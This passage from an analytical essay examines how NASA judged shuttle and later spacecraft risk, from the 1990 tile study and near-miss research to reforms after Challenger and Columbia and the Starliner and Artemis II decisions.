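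NASA had mapped the debris damage after each of the first 33 flights. When Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck overlaid the maps, they saw a cluster of hits under the right wing. A fuel line ran down that side of the external tank, and small pieces of foam had been coming off where it was attached. They also obtained estimates of where falling foam would go, which showed that pieces from the top or middle of the tank could hit the tiles under the wings. No single flight's map would have revealed the cluster, and a review that dealt with changes since the last flight gave NASA little reason to combine all 33.

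The study also found that some tiles that had passed NASA's pull test were so badly glued that a large piece of debris, or perhaps ordinary vibration, could dislodge them. At least one technician, under pressure to finish, had been spitting into the glue to make it set faster. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck estimated that tile failures would destroy one orbiter in 1,000 flights, and that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of that risk. They advised NASA to inspect the glue under those tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters. They calculated that better maintenance of this kind could reduce the risk from tiles by about 70 percent.

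The study did not predict what happened to Columbia. Paté-Cornell acknowledges that she generally did not examine the carbon panels on the front of the wings, where the foam made the hole. The cluster was under the right wing, while the fatal piece of foam came from the bipod and hit the left. The estimated risk was also low enough to tolerate. At 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of losing an orbiter to tile damage over the next 80 flights was about 8 percent. But the study had identified the general way an orbiter could be lost, with foam breaking the heat shield and heat then destroying the orbiter, and it had recommended doing something about the foam.

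### What NASA did with the tile study

Paté-Cornell delivered the report in December 1990, and three NASA centers responded differently. Kennedy, where technicians maintained the tiles, used the map of critical tiles to decide which ones to inspect first. NASA also raised the technicians' pay, because low wages had been driving experienced workers into other jobs. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), Paté-Cornell was told that Marshall had reinforced the attachment of the foam, but foam continued to fall. Johnson, which set the maintenance procedures, decided that the report did not justify changing them.

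The division of work helps to explain this. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that NASA managed the tank and the tiles separately, at different centers. A study that followed debris from the tank to the tiles had no single owner who could act on all its findings. Flight readiness reviews brought the projects together, but each project reported on its own hardware.

NASA later thought the estimate was too high, since several years had passed without a lost tile, and asked a contractor to redo it. The contractor counted tiles that had come off in flight, whereas the original study had counted badly glued tiles. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

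Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor had picked the wrong warning sign. Lost tiles were so rare that one or two could change the estimate threefold. Badly glued tiles were more common, and technicians could find them before any fell off. The safety office's 99 percent estimate for the bipod foam had a similar weakness, because it depended on which flights and losses the office counted.

Other analysts included the tile study in a larger assessment of the shuttle's risk, and Johnson later revisited it to try to lower its risk estimate. Otherwise NASA largely forgot it. On February 2, 2003, the day after Columbia broke up, the agency asked Paté-Cornell for a copy because it had lost its own.

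## Does a run of successes make people accept more risk?

NASA asked a contractor to redo the estimate of tile risk because several years had passed without a lost tile. Many accounts of the two accidents describe similar reasoning. In Vaughan's theory, each safe return became a precedent for the next approval. Starbuck and Milliken thought repeated success changed people's beliefs about the risk, and the slides for STS-113 listed the number of past flights as a reason to launch. A good record does justify some confidence. To blame success for the approvals, one has to show that it makes people more confident than they should be, preferably with evidence from outside the two accidents.

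### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, and that one flight's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving it gives this 95 percent upper bound:

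*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of a loss was still about 12 percent per flight, so the record was consistent with losing one flight in nine.

The true risk may have been much lower than the upper bound, but 24 safe flights gave very little evidence for choosing between lower figures. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, a run of 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance of happening. If it was 1 in 100,000, the run was almost certain. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in the lower one. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

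Before Columbia's last mission, the shuttle had flown 112 times without a loss caused by foam, which gives a bound of about 2.6 percent for such losses. Those flights include the loss of Challenger, so the bound for losses from any cause is about 4.2 percent.

All these figures assume that the flights are alike. After the Challenger accident, a manager responsible for the boosters made the same assumption in defending the launch, saying that NASA was taking "essentially the same risk on Jan. 28 that we have been ever since" it first saw eroded rings (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*). But no earlier shuttle had flown with its O-rings anywhere near 31°F. Reviewers who count only flights similar to the one they are about to approve have a much shorter record to rely on.

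| Flights counted | Number | Upper bound on the chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| All flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12% |
| Those with O-rings at 63°F or below | 4 | 53% |
| Those with O-rings at 31°F or below | 0 | None |
| All flights before Columbia's last, counting only losses caused by foam | 112 | 2.6% |
| Those known at the time to have lost bipod foam | 4 | 53% |

The bound is as high as 53 percent because four safe returns are very little evidence of safety. It does not mean that half of such flights would have ended in disaster. Every flight also differs from the others in some way, so reviewers could keep excluding flights until none were left. They need a physical reason for leaving flights out. Thiokol had given one for temperature in February 1985, when it said that cold had made blow-by more likely.

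### What a damaged part adds

Richard Feynman argued that NASA could learn more from its flights than how many had landed safely. He wrote that if the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen only perfect flights. Instead, it had also seen troubles and near failures, which would be expected if the chance was much higher.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a seal is either sound or flawed, and engineers think it has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. Sound seals come back scorched from 2 percent of flights and never fail. Flawed seals come back scorched from 49 percent of flights, come back clean from another 49 percent, and destroy the vehicle on the remaining 2 percent. Then one flight returns safely with a scorched seal.

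A reviewer who records only the safe return, and reasons correctly from that record, will lower the estimated chance of a flaw slightly, from 10 percent to 9.8 percent. If the reviewer also records the scorching, the same reasoning will raise the estimate to 73 percent, and the estimated chance of losing the next flight will rise from 0.2 percent to about 1.5 percent.

Damage is evidence of a problem with a part only if it is more common when there is a problem. If sound seals also came back scorched half the time, a reviewer could learn almost nothing from the scorching. The argument is therefore weaker for ordinary tile damage. Like O-ring erosion, tile damage violated NASA's design requirements, but it was so routine that reviewers learned little about the danger of the next flight from another set of small hits.

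Feynman compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is "little comfort for the next". The comparison is a little unfair, because a player knows the gun is loaded, while NASA's managers thought they had shown that the erosion was harmless. Feynman argued that they did not understand the erosion well enough to show that. Their model assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted line and others half as high. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, but reviewers in 1984 accepted a margin of about 5 percent.

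He also explained why he disliked the "safety factor of three" that managers cited the night before the launch. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, nobody would say the bridge has a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

### Estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. But the shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the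 risk of a booster failure on each flight.

NASA officials objected that the rockets Ullian had studied carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Engineers also disagreed with one another, however, about the risk from the shuttle's main engines. Marshall's engineers estimated it at 1 in 300, and the managers above them at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

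The shuttle's successes probably did not produce the managers' figure either. The NASA document with the phrase about 1.0 is dated February 1985, when the shuttle had flown 15 times, too few for anyone to derive a figure near 1 in 100,000. The officials appealed to the history of human spaceflight and to the judgment of engineers. Their estimate is good evidence of overconfidence, but it does not show that a run of safe shuttle flights caused that overconfidence.

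The main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger, provide better evidence. Feynman examined them to find out whether the boosters were a special case. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the certified time. Later it applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then limited the blades to 1,375 seconds, abandoning the factor of two.

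People at NASA defended this limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that broke completely. By that definition no engine had failed, and NASA treated the cracks as a maintenance problem, much as it later treated foam as a "turnaround" issue.

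Feynman conceded that flying with these blades might be safe, and engineers may since have fixed the cracking by changing the blades' shape. The engines are a useful comparison because NASA loosened its standard in a similar way for a part that did not destroy a shuttle. Investigators therefore cannot have found the pattern only because they knew which part had failed. The comparison also suggests that a loosened standard is a poor predictor of which part will fail.

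### Near misses in the laboratory

Historical records cannot show what managers would have decided without the earlier successes, but experiments can test how past outcomes affect people's judgment. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as well as the one who succeeded, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

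A manager whose project had a near miss and one whose project failed deserved similar ratings if only luck separated the two outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that organizations lose a chance to learn when they do not hold managers accountable for near misses. Nobody at NASA had to defend flying with damaged O-rings as they would have had to defend losing a shuttle.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses affect people's later choices. In one experiment, participants read data on past failures, and half the conditions included an extra paragraph describing near misses. The materials also included a simulated operation where participants entered daily decisions and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Students received payoffs, which gave them some reason to take the choices seriously. People who had the near-miss information were more likely to choose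 the riskier option.

The participants felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. When a vehicle survives a hazard several times, people may learn that the hazard is less dangerous than the failure data suggest, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that such learning did not fully account for their results. If they are right, a review board could write down the same risk estimate at every meeting and still become more willing to fly.

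Later studies extended the finding to other hazards. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after experiencing a near miss.

People can interpret the same near miss differently, and their interpretation also affects how they judge later risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, explains the researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which people believe their precautions worked, and "vulnerable"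 ones, in which they believe they were lucky.

Mission 51-B was open to both interpretations. The first O-ring in a nozzle joint failed and the second held, so a manager could say that the backup had done its job. An engineer could answer that hot gas had also eroded the backup, which had no other seal behind it. The reason Mulloy gave headquarters for accepting the damage was closer to the first interpretation. STS-27R is harder to see as resilient, because an antenna plate happened to lie under the missing tile.

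The experiments differ most from a flight readiness review in how they treat luck. The researchers decided in advance that luck had played a part and wrote the scenario to fit, whereas people at NASA disagreed about whether it had. The experiments make it plausible that reviewers gave luck too little weight, but they cannot show whether the safe return or his technical argument about the leak check reassured Mulloy.

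Another difference is that the participants chose individually, while a board's members argue and may begin from different interpretations. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures one such difference: whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss scenario. A board might therefore benefit from a few easily alarmed members if the others listen to them, though a questionnaire cannot show whether they would.

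### Can the effect be reduced?

Organizations may be able to make people take near misses more seriously. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* combines laboratory experiments with reports of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions. NASA staff reported more near misses when the agency emphasized safety and when the project was especially important. In experiments, short messages about accountability, the importance of a project and the need for caution led MBA students, NASA managers and NASA contractors to examine near misses more critically.

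The data from uncrewed missions come from real work, which is their main advantage over the experiments. But NASA changed in ways other than safety from one period to another, and important projects may have had more staff to write reports. Design World adds that Columbia launched when near-miss reporting was low. That is suggestive, but reports about uncrewed spacecraft are weak evidence of how much risk the shuttle's managers were willing to accept.

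Reporting a near miss is also not enough by itself. Thiokol and Marshall reported the damage from 51-C in great detail, but managers still approved the next flight.

Dillon, Tinsley, Cronin and Peter Madsen wrote most of these papers, and Tinsley acknowledges funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation. This makes independent tests more valuable. Experiments on repeated gambles offer some outside support, because people who see the results of their choices tend to take more risks than people who do not. The gambles are less like NASA's situation, though, since nobody has to judge whether a good outcome came from luck or engineering.

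### Launch failures as teachers

If near misses look like successes, organizations should learn more from outright failures. Madsen and Desai (2010) tested this in *Failing to learn?* on organizations that launched vehicles into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that failures improved later performance more than successes did, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. How much an organization learned also depended on its experience and the size of the failure.

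The launch industry suits this kind of research because, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out, its failures are high profile and hard to hide. Near misses are much easier to overlook. Madsen and Desai mainly measured the numbers of past successes and failures, and a launch like 51-B, whose boosters worked despite a failed O-ring, would normally count as a success. Their study therefore can't show whether organizations learned from such damage or ignored it.

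It also measured performance rather than people's willingness to take risks. Organizations might learn little from success because managers become complacent, or because a working rocket gives engineers nothing to investigate. Georgetown University gives a version of the first explanation in its description of a later study of airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, saying that success leads organizations to settle into routines and spend less effort looking for improvements.

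Researchers in this field often use the numbers of earlier successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows a more basic problem with the statistics, which is that this method can find learning where none exists. Its simulations gave each attempt a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so past results could not affect future ones. The standard method still often reported a statistically significant effect, in which failures seemed to make later failures less likely and successes seemed to make them more likely.

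We can see why by dividing the attempts into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes goes up, so the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. Fitting a line to these data will therefore make successes appear to lead to failure, even if the results came from rolling dice.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies the same method to real liver transplants in the United States. The apparent learning was only about half as strong as in random data. A different method, based on recent results, showed no sign of learning. If a patient had died within a day, the next patient at the same center was, if anything, more likely to die, by about 0.7 percentage points over a base rate of about 1.2 percent.

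The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among its examples of the standard method but does not say that their result is wrong. Their other controls may have reduced the problem. Until someone reanalyzes the launch data with a better method, their study is weak support for the idea that people learn the wrong lesson from success.

### Thirty-three studies of normalization

The 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues is the broadest attempt to see whether the process Vaughan described at NASA occurs elsewhere. They searched four databases in February 2021 and kept 33 works on high-risk industries, leaving out any that discussed only the shuttle. Fourteen concerned healthcare, nine concerned energy, chemicals and similar industries, and ten covered other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

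Authors writing about medicine, rail and aviation have described people getting used to risks when nothing bad happened. Clinicians disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anesthesia so that the next operation could start sooner. Some train drivers passed so many caution signals that they could go a whole journey without seeing a clear one. In interviews, experienced pilots said they had got used to flying in bad weather.

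But most of these examples involve people departing from procedures, which is how Sedlar and colleagues define normalization of deviance. Vaughan's theory concerns people who followed procedures, so the examples, though relevant, do not test it directly.

The methods limit the conclusions further. Sedlar and colleagues did not rate the quality of the evidence, because the standard tools do not suit conceptual papers or case studies. Thirteen of the 33 works were purely conceptual, and most of the rest examined past accidents or interviewed staff. Three analyzed malpractice or incident claims (samples of 19, 25 and 34), which leave out shortcuts that never hurt anyone. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen have since tested the review's framework on incidents in the energy industry, but this also leaves out the harmless shortcuts.

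Judging by the methods listed in the review, none of the 33 works followed a group over time and measured whether its tolerance for a risk grew after each success, which would be the most direct test of the mechanism. Researchers could ask reviewers to rate the same set of anomalies every few months and compare the ratings of those who had seen a run of good outcomes with the ratings of those who had not.

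The closest evidence for the shuttle comes from a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues, which Sedlar and colleagues summarize. Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each mission and found that the number fell in the years before Challenger and again before Columbia. They think staff had stopped reporting things they had come to regard as normal. The number could also have fallen because engineers were fixing problems as the program gained experience. The count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but for the O-rings, NASA's records can. Gas eroded rings in both nozzle joints on 61-B, yet the next Level I review heard that the flight had no anomalies.

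## Did changing the reviews change the decisions?

NASA reformed its reviews after each shuttle accident, so its later decisions offer a rough test of the explanations for the earlier ones. If individual managers were the problem, decisions should have improved once NASA replaced them and made sure that warnings reached the top. Vaughan's theory implies that new managers would repeat the pattern until NASA changed its structure and culture. If schedule pressure was the main cause, decisions should have improved little unless the White House and Congress gave NASA enough money for its goals. If Downer is right that accepting anomalies is ordinary engineering, no reform will fully solve the problem, because some tests will always miss a condition that matters.

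The results are mixed, and the effect of the reviews is hard to isolate because NASA changed many things at once. The reforms after Challenger did not stop NASA from accepting foam loss. After Columbia, senior officials put their objections in writing, and NASA did far more testing before some launches. But in 2024 it launched two astronauts in a capsule whose thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, even though it had not solved the problem.

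| Decision | Fault known beforehand | Main support for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Launch STS-121, July 2006 | Foam still coming off the tank | A modified tank, inspection in orbit, refuge on the space station |
| Hold STS-119, February 2009 | A valve that broke on the previous flight | Too little evidence about what another break would do |
| Launch Starliner with a crew, June 2024 | Thruster failures on two earlier flights | Acceptance of a heat problem that NASA had not resolved |
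| Return Starliner empty, September 2024 | More thruster failures | Doubts that ground tests had not settled |
| Launch Artemis II, April 2026 | Heat shield damage on the previous flight | New tests and a changed return path |

### What NASA changed after Challenger

Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA replaced managers and made more changes than the Rogers Commission had asked for. Engineers repeated the analysis of how each part could fail, reviewed the Critical Items List, fixed what they could and shortened the list. NASA also began recording all anomalies so that staff could track a problem from flight to flight. Had such records existed in 1985, they might have exposed the booster project's failure to report O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

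Working engineers, who had previously attended only the lower-level reviews, could now take part at every level. Astronauts moved into management, joined the final review and signed the launch authorization.

The headquarters safety office opened in July 1986 without the direct authority the commission had wanted it to have, but it soon began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, so a safety manager who held up a program was delaying a source of the office's own funds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had not centralized the funding by 2003.

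### Why the pattern came back

NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents. Each safe return made it easier to believe the shuttle was a routine vehicle, and so to justify spending less on safety. Vaughan argues that this belief survived because the Rogers Commission mostly blamed managers and procedures. The commission never told NASA to examine its culture, and it made the agency responsible for matching its goals to its budget, although the White House and Congress controlled the money.

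Funding rose after Challenger and then fell again. The administrator Daniel Goldin introduced the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and NASA had a new schedule to keep for the space station. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA's staff gave up tens of thousands of required inspections and would rely more on reviews and performance figures. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs. NASA's outside safety panel nevertheless concluded that November that the change had not created unacceptable risks.

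Three years later, after several close calls, an independent team told NASA that the shuttle program was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so it could stop any flight. That October, Jerry Smelser's slides again listed the shuttle's past flights as a reason to accept foam loss.

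The 1999 warning went directly to NASA and described the flaw in the agency's reasoning, which counts against the view that NASA's main problem was that bad news did not travel upward. But the warning was general, and acting on it would have meant reopening particular decisions that the program considered settled.

This history is evidence against the idea that replacing managers was enough. It helps much less in deciding between culture and schedule pressure as explanations, because NASA left its safety structure half reformed while budget pressure returned. Vaughan also points out that hindsight hides whatever the reforms achieved. Any accidents they prevented during those 87 flights would have gone unrecorded.

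Some changes may even have done harm. When Boeing relocated staff who worked on the shuttle, NASA lost track of how many had left, and their departure weakened Boeing's analysis of the foam strike on Columbia.

### An independent technical authority

In its first briefings, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the board found that safety staff had often accepted serious risks without supporting analysis. It concluded that engineers outside the program needed power over technical decisions, not just more opportunity to comment on them.

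The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Under this arrangement, Ron Dittemore's board, which had a launch schedule to protect, could not have decided on its own to treat the foam loss on STS-112 as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

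When the board announced that it would recommend a new safety center, NASA started designing one before it had the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center would re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle program. This addressed a weakness in reviews that covered only changes since the last flight. But the center was not the authority the board had in mind, and Vaughan doubted that it would have the influence to overturn long-accepted judgments about risk.

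NASA then worked on the authority, which was controversial inside the agency, partly because people disagreed about who should be accountable. In 2005 it gave selected engineers formal "warrants" over the requirements in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that April, soon replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering departments at NASA's centers. The chief engineer and the head of safety now led lines of authority separate from the shuttle program, and people who disagreed with a decision could appeal as far as the administrator. This was less than the board had recommended, because the administrator had the final say and was also responsible for the budget and the schedule.

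Changing the culture was harder to organize. NASA invited proposals on December 16, 2003, and at first gave bidders until January 6. It wanted survey data within six months and a new culture within three years. Only 40 percent of staff answered the winning contractor's survey, and the contractor's program mainly taught managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan, who had helped write the board's report and was not a neutral judge, thought the program left schedule pressure and the distribution of power unchanged.

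### STS-121: flying over two objections

The first flight after Columbia, STS-114 in July 2005, showed that NASA had not solved the foam problem. Engineers had removed the bipod ramps, but a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off a different ramp, though it missed Discovery. NASA stopped flying for almost another year and removed that ramp as well. It kept more than 30 smaller ice/frost ramps, which insulated brackets on the side of the tank. Engineers did not yet have a new design for them, and program managers preferred to test one large change to the tank at a time.

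At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, who was still NASA's head of safety, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching until NASA had fixed the ice/frost ramps. Both recorded their position as "no-go". Griffin heard their arguments and decided to launch.

O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision because they thought the foam was a greater threat to the orbiter than to the crew. Astronauts would inspect the heat shield in orbit, using sensors on a long boom. If they found serious damage, they could wait on the space station for another shuttle to fetch them. Griffin also argued that more delay would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, creating schedule pressure later.

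NASA's flight rationale included wind tunnel tests and analysis that supported removing the large ramp, as well as a rescue plan, which Columbia's crew never had. The case for keeping the ice/frost ramps relied more on the fact that they had flown before.

Discovery lifted off on July 4 and landed safely. That is weak evidence for Griffin's judgment, since an orbiter would probably have survived one flight even if the ramps were as dangerous as the two officials feared. October 2002 is a better comparison, because O'Connor had questioned the foam rationale then too, and reviewers changed a label and signed. In 2006 two senior officials put their opposition in writing, and Griffin had to explain why he overruled them.

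STS-121 also weakens the Rogers Commission's belief that senior officials would have stopped Challenger if they had known all the facts, because Griffin knew the facts and still launched. His decision is easier to defend than the decision to launch Challenger, however, because the astronauts could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if he had been wrong.

### STS-119: waiting for better evidence

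Three valves on the orbiter controlled the flow of hydrogen gas that kept the external tank pressurized. During Endeavour's launch in November 2008, a piece broke off one of them. The break did not harm the mission, but engineers worried that on another flight a fragment might puncture a pipe downstream. Discovery was due to fly STS-119 the following February.

Managers met on February 20 for a review that lasted about 13 hours. Engineers and safety officials did not think they had enough evidence to fly, and William Gerstenmaier, NASA's head of space operations, postponed the launch. He had a reason to hurry, because a Russian crew was due at the station in late March and a long delay would push the shuttle into April.

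Teams at several NASA centers studied what a valve fragment would do to the pipes. Engineers also found that an electromagnetic test could detect small cracks in the valves, so technicians could choose valves with no detectable cracks. On March 6, a further review approved the launch, and Discovery flew nine days later.

Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle would fail on the night before Challenger's launch, but in February 2009 uncertainty was enough reason to wait. NASA then based its flight rationale on new tests instead of the many flights on which the valves had worked.

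The reforms may deserve only limited credit for this, because the broken valve was a new problem from the most recent flight. NASA's reviews had often handled such problems well, as they did with the launch pad's firing system before STS-113. STS-121 is a more relevant test of whether NASA had changed how it treated a familiar anomaly, and it showed only partial change.

### Starliner: accepting a problem without solving it

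After retiring the shuttle in 2011, NASA paid companies to carry its astronauts to the space station. SpaceX built the Dragon capsule, which began regular crewed flights in 2020, and Boeing built the Starliner.

Starliner's thrusters, the small engines that steer it, had a poor record before anyone flew on it. Ten failed on its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, after a clock error made the spacecraft fire them too much, and three failed on the second, in May 2022. In a letter to staff reported by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause of a problem or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Sometimes they had got even the immediate cause wrong.

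Before the 2019 flight, tests had already indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified to withstand. NASA's later investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that the agency accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". The investigators judged the flight rationale inadequate.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off aboard Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

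The dissent that The Space Review quotes is mainly about what happened next. Some people felt that managers would not give up on returning the crew in the capsule unless NASA showed it was unsafe. Robert Lund had felt a similar need to prove danger in 1986. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Teams also complained about having too little time to study the data.

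NASA's leaders nevertheless chose the safer option, deciding on August 24 to send Starliner home empty, according to The Space Review. The astronauts returned on a Dragon the following March. Starliner landed safely in September, but another thruster failed on the way down. If the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. The safe landing does not make the decision a mistake, since managers could not fully explain the thruster failures and had another way to bring the astronauts home.

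An investigation team that NASA chartered in February 2025 interviewed 66 people and issued a 312-page report. The team named three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft
- Boeing's weak systems engineering, which let the thrusters operate outside the limits engineers had tested
- a culture that accepted more risk in order to have two successful providers

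The first cause limits any technical authority, because engineers with the power to object cannot use it well if the contract does not give them the information they need. The third cause looks very much like Vaughan's culture of production. NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two providers had influenced engineering decisions, and witnesses told investigators that the program's management "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Schedule pressure also mattered. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

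These interviews took place after the mission had gone wrong, so hindsight may have affected what people remembered, but the evidence for the earlier thruster failures and the unresolved heat problem does not depend on anyone's memory.

NASA did not declare a mishap after the Starliner flight, even though the costs were a hundred times the threshold for a Type A mishap, the most serious category. As with the foam loss on STS-112, it avoided the label that would have forced a fuller response. Concern for the program's reputation influenced the decision. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, argued that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew should return. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap in February 2026.

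Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. The next flight will carry only cargo, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives its date as January 2027. *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (Fortune, 2026) reports that astronauts will wait until 2028 because of further safety redesigns. NASA is now waiting for evidence that it did not wait for in 2024. But it still wants two providers, so the pressure that investigators identified remains.

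### Artemis II: a damaged heat shield and a new prediction

NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, in December 2022. Its heat shield was made of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away smoothly as it absorbs heat, but the shield had cracked and lost pieces in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general listed the shield among several anomalies that posed significant risks to the crew of the next flight, Artemis II (NASA OIG, 2024).

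Engineers found that trapped gas had damaged Orion's heat shield. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of it and entered again. Between the dips, the shield stayed hot enough to produce gas, but char formed too slowly to let the gas escape, and the pressure cracked the shield's Avcoat. NASA explains that ground tests before the flight missed this because they used too much heat, which formed a porous char that let the gas out.

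This is close to the kind of accident Downer describes, in which engineers test carefully but reproduce the wrong conditions. According to The Space Review, senior NASA official Amit Kshatriya told reporters that "a lot of little links in the error chain" had prevented NASA from predicting the damage. Better reviews might not have caught the problem before Artemis I, but they could still affect what NASA did afterwards.

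NASA took about 200 samples from the heat shield, ran 121 tests in eight campaigns, and reproduced the cracking on the ground. The best evidence came from Artemis I itself, where patches of the shield that had been porous from the start neither cracked nor lost char. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed about the cause.

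In late 2024 NASA decided to keep the heat shield it had already built for Artemis II and to bring Orion home by a shorter path, without the second entry. Isaacman, who became administrator a year later, reviewed the decision and upheld it.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, had flown on STS-114 and once run engineering at Johnson. He told AccuWeather that NASA could have solved the problem long before but had kept "kicking the can down the road". Idle Words' *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* pointed out that NASA was relying on the same models that had failed to predict the damage. The essay argued that engineers could make a small sample flake but could not predict how a full-size shield would behave on the new path.

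Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team. He told KEYT that this was "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but he supported the flight. In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and Olivas to question the engineers. Zimmerman writes in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda left unconvinced.

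The journalist Eric Berger, quoted in *Moon Monday #257*, reported that the engineers had also studied what would happen if they were wrong and large chunks of the shield came away completely. They concluded that the structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive.

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, with four people on board, and splashed down nine days later. Its heat shield lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to NASA's October 15 analysis, as reported in EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA (2026) had already found that the lost pieces were smaller and that the shield behaved as it had in ground tests.

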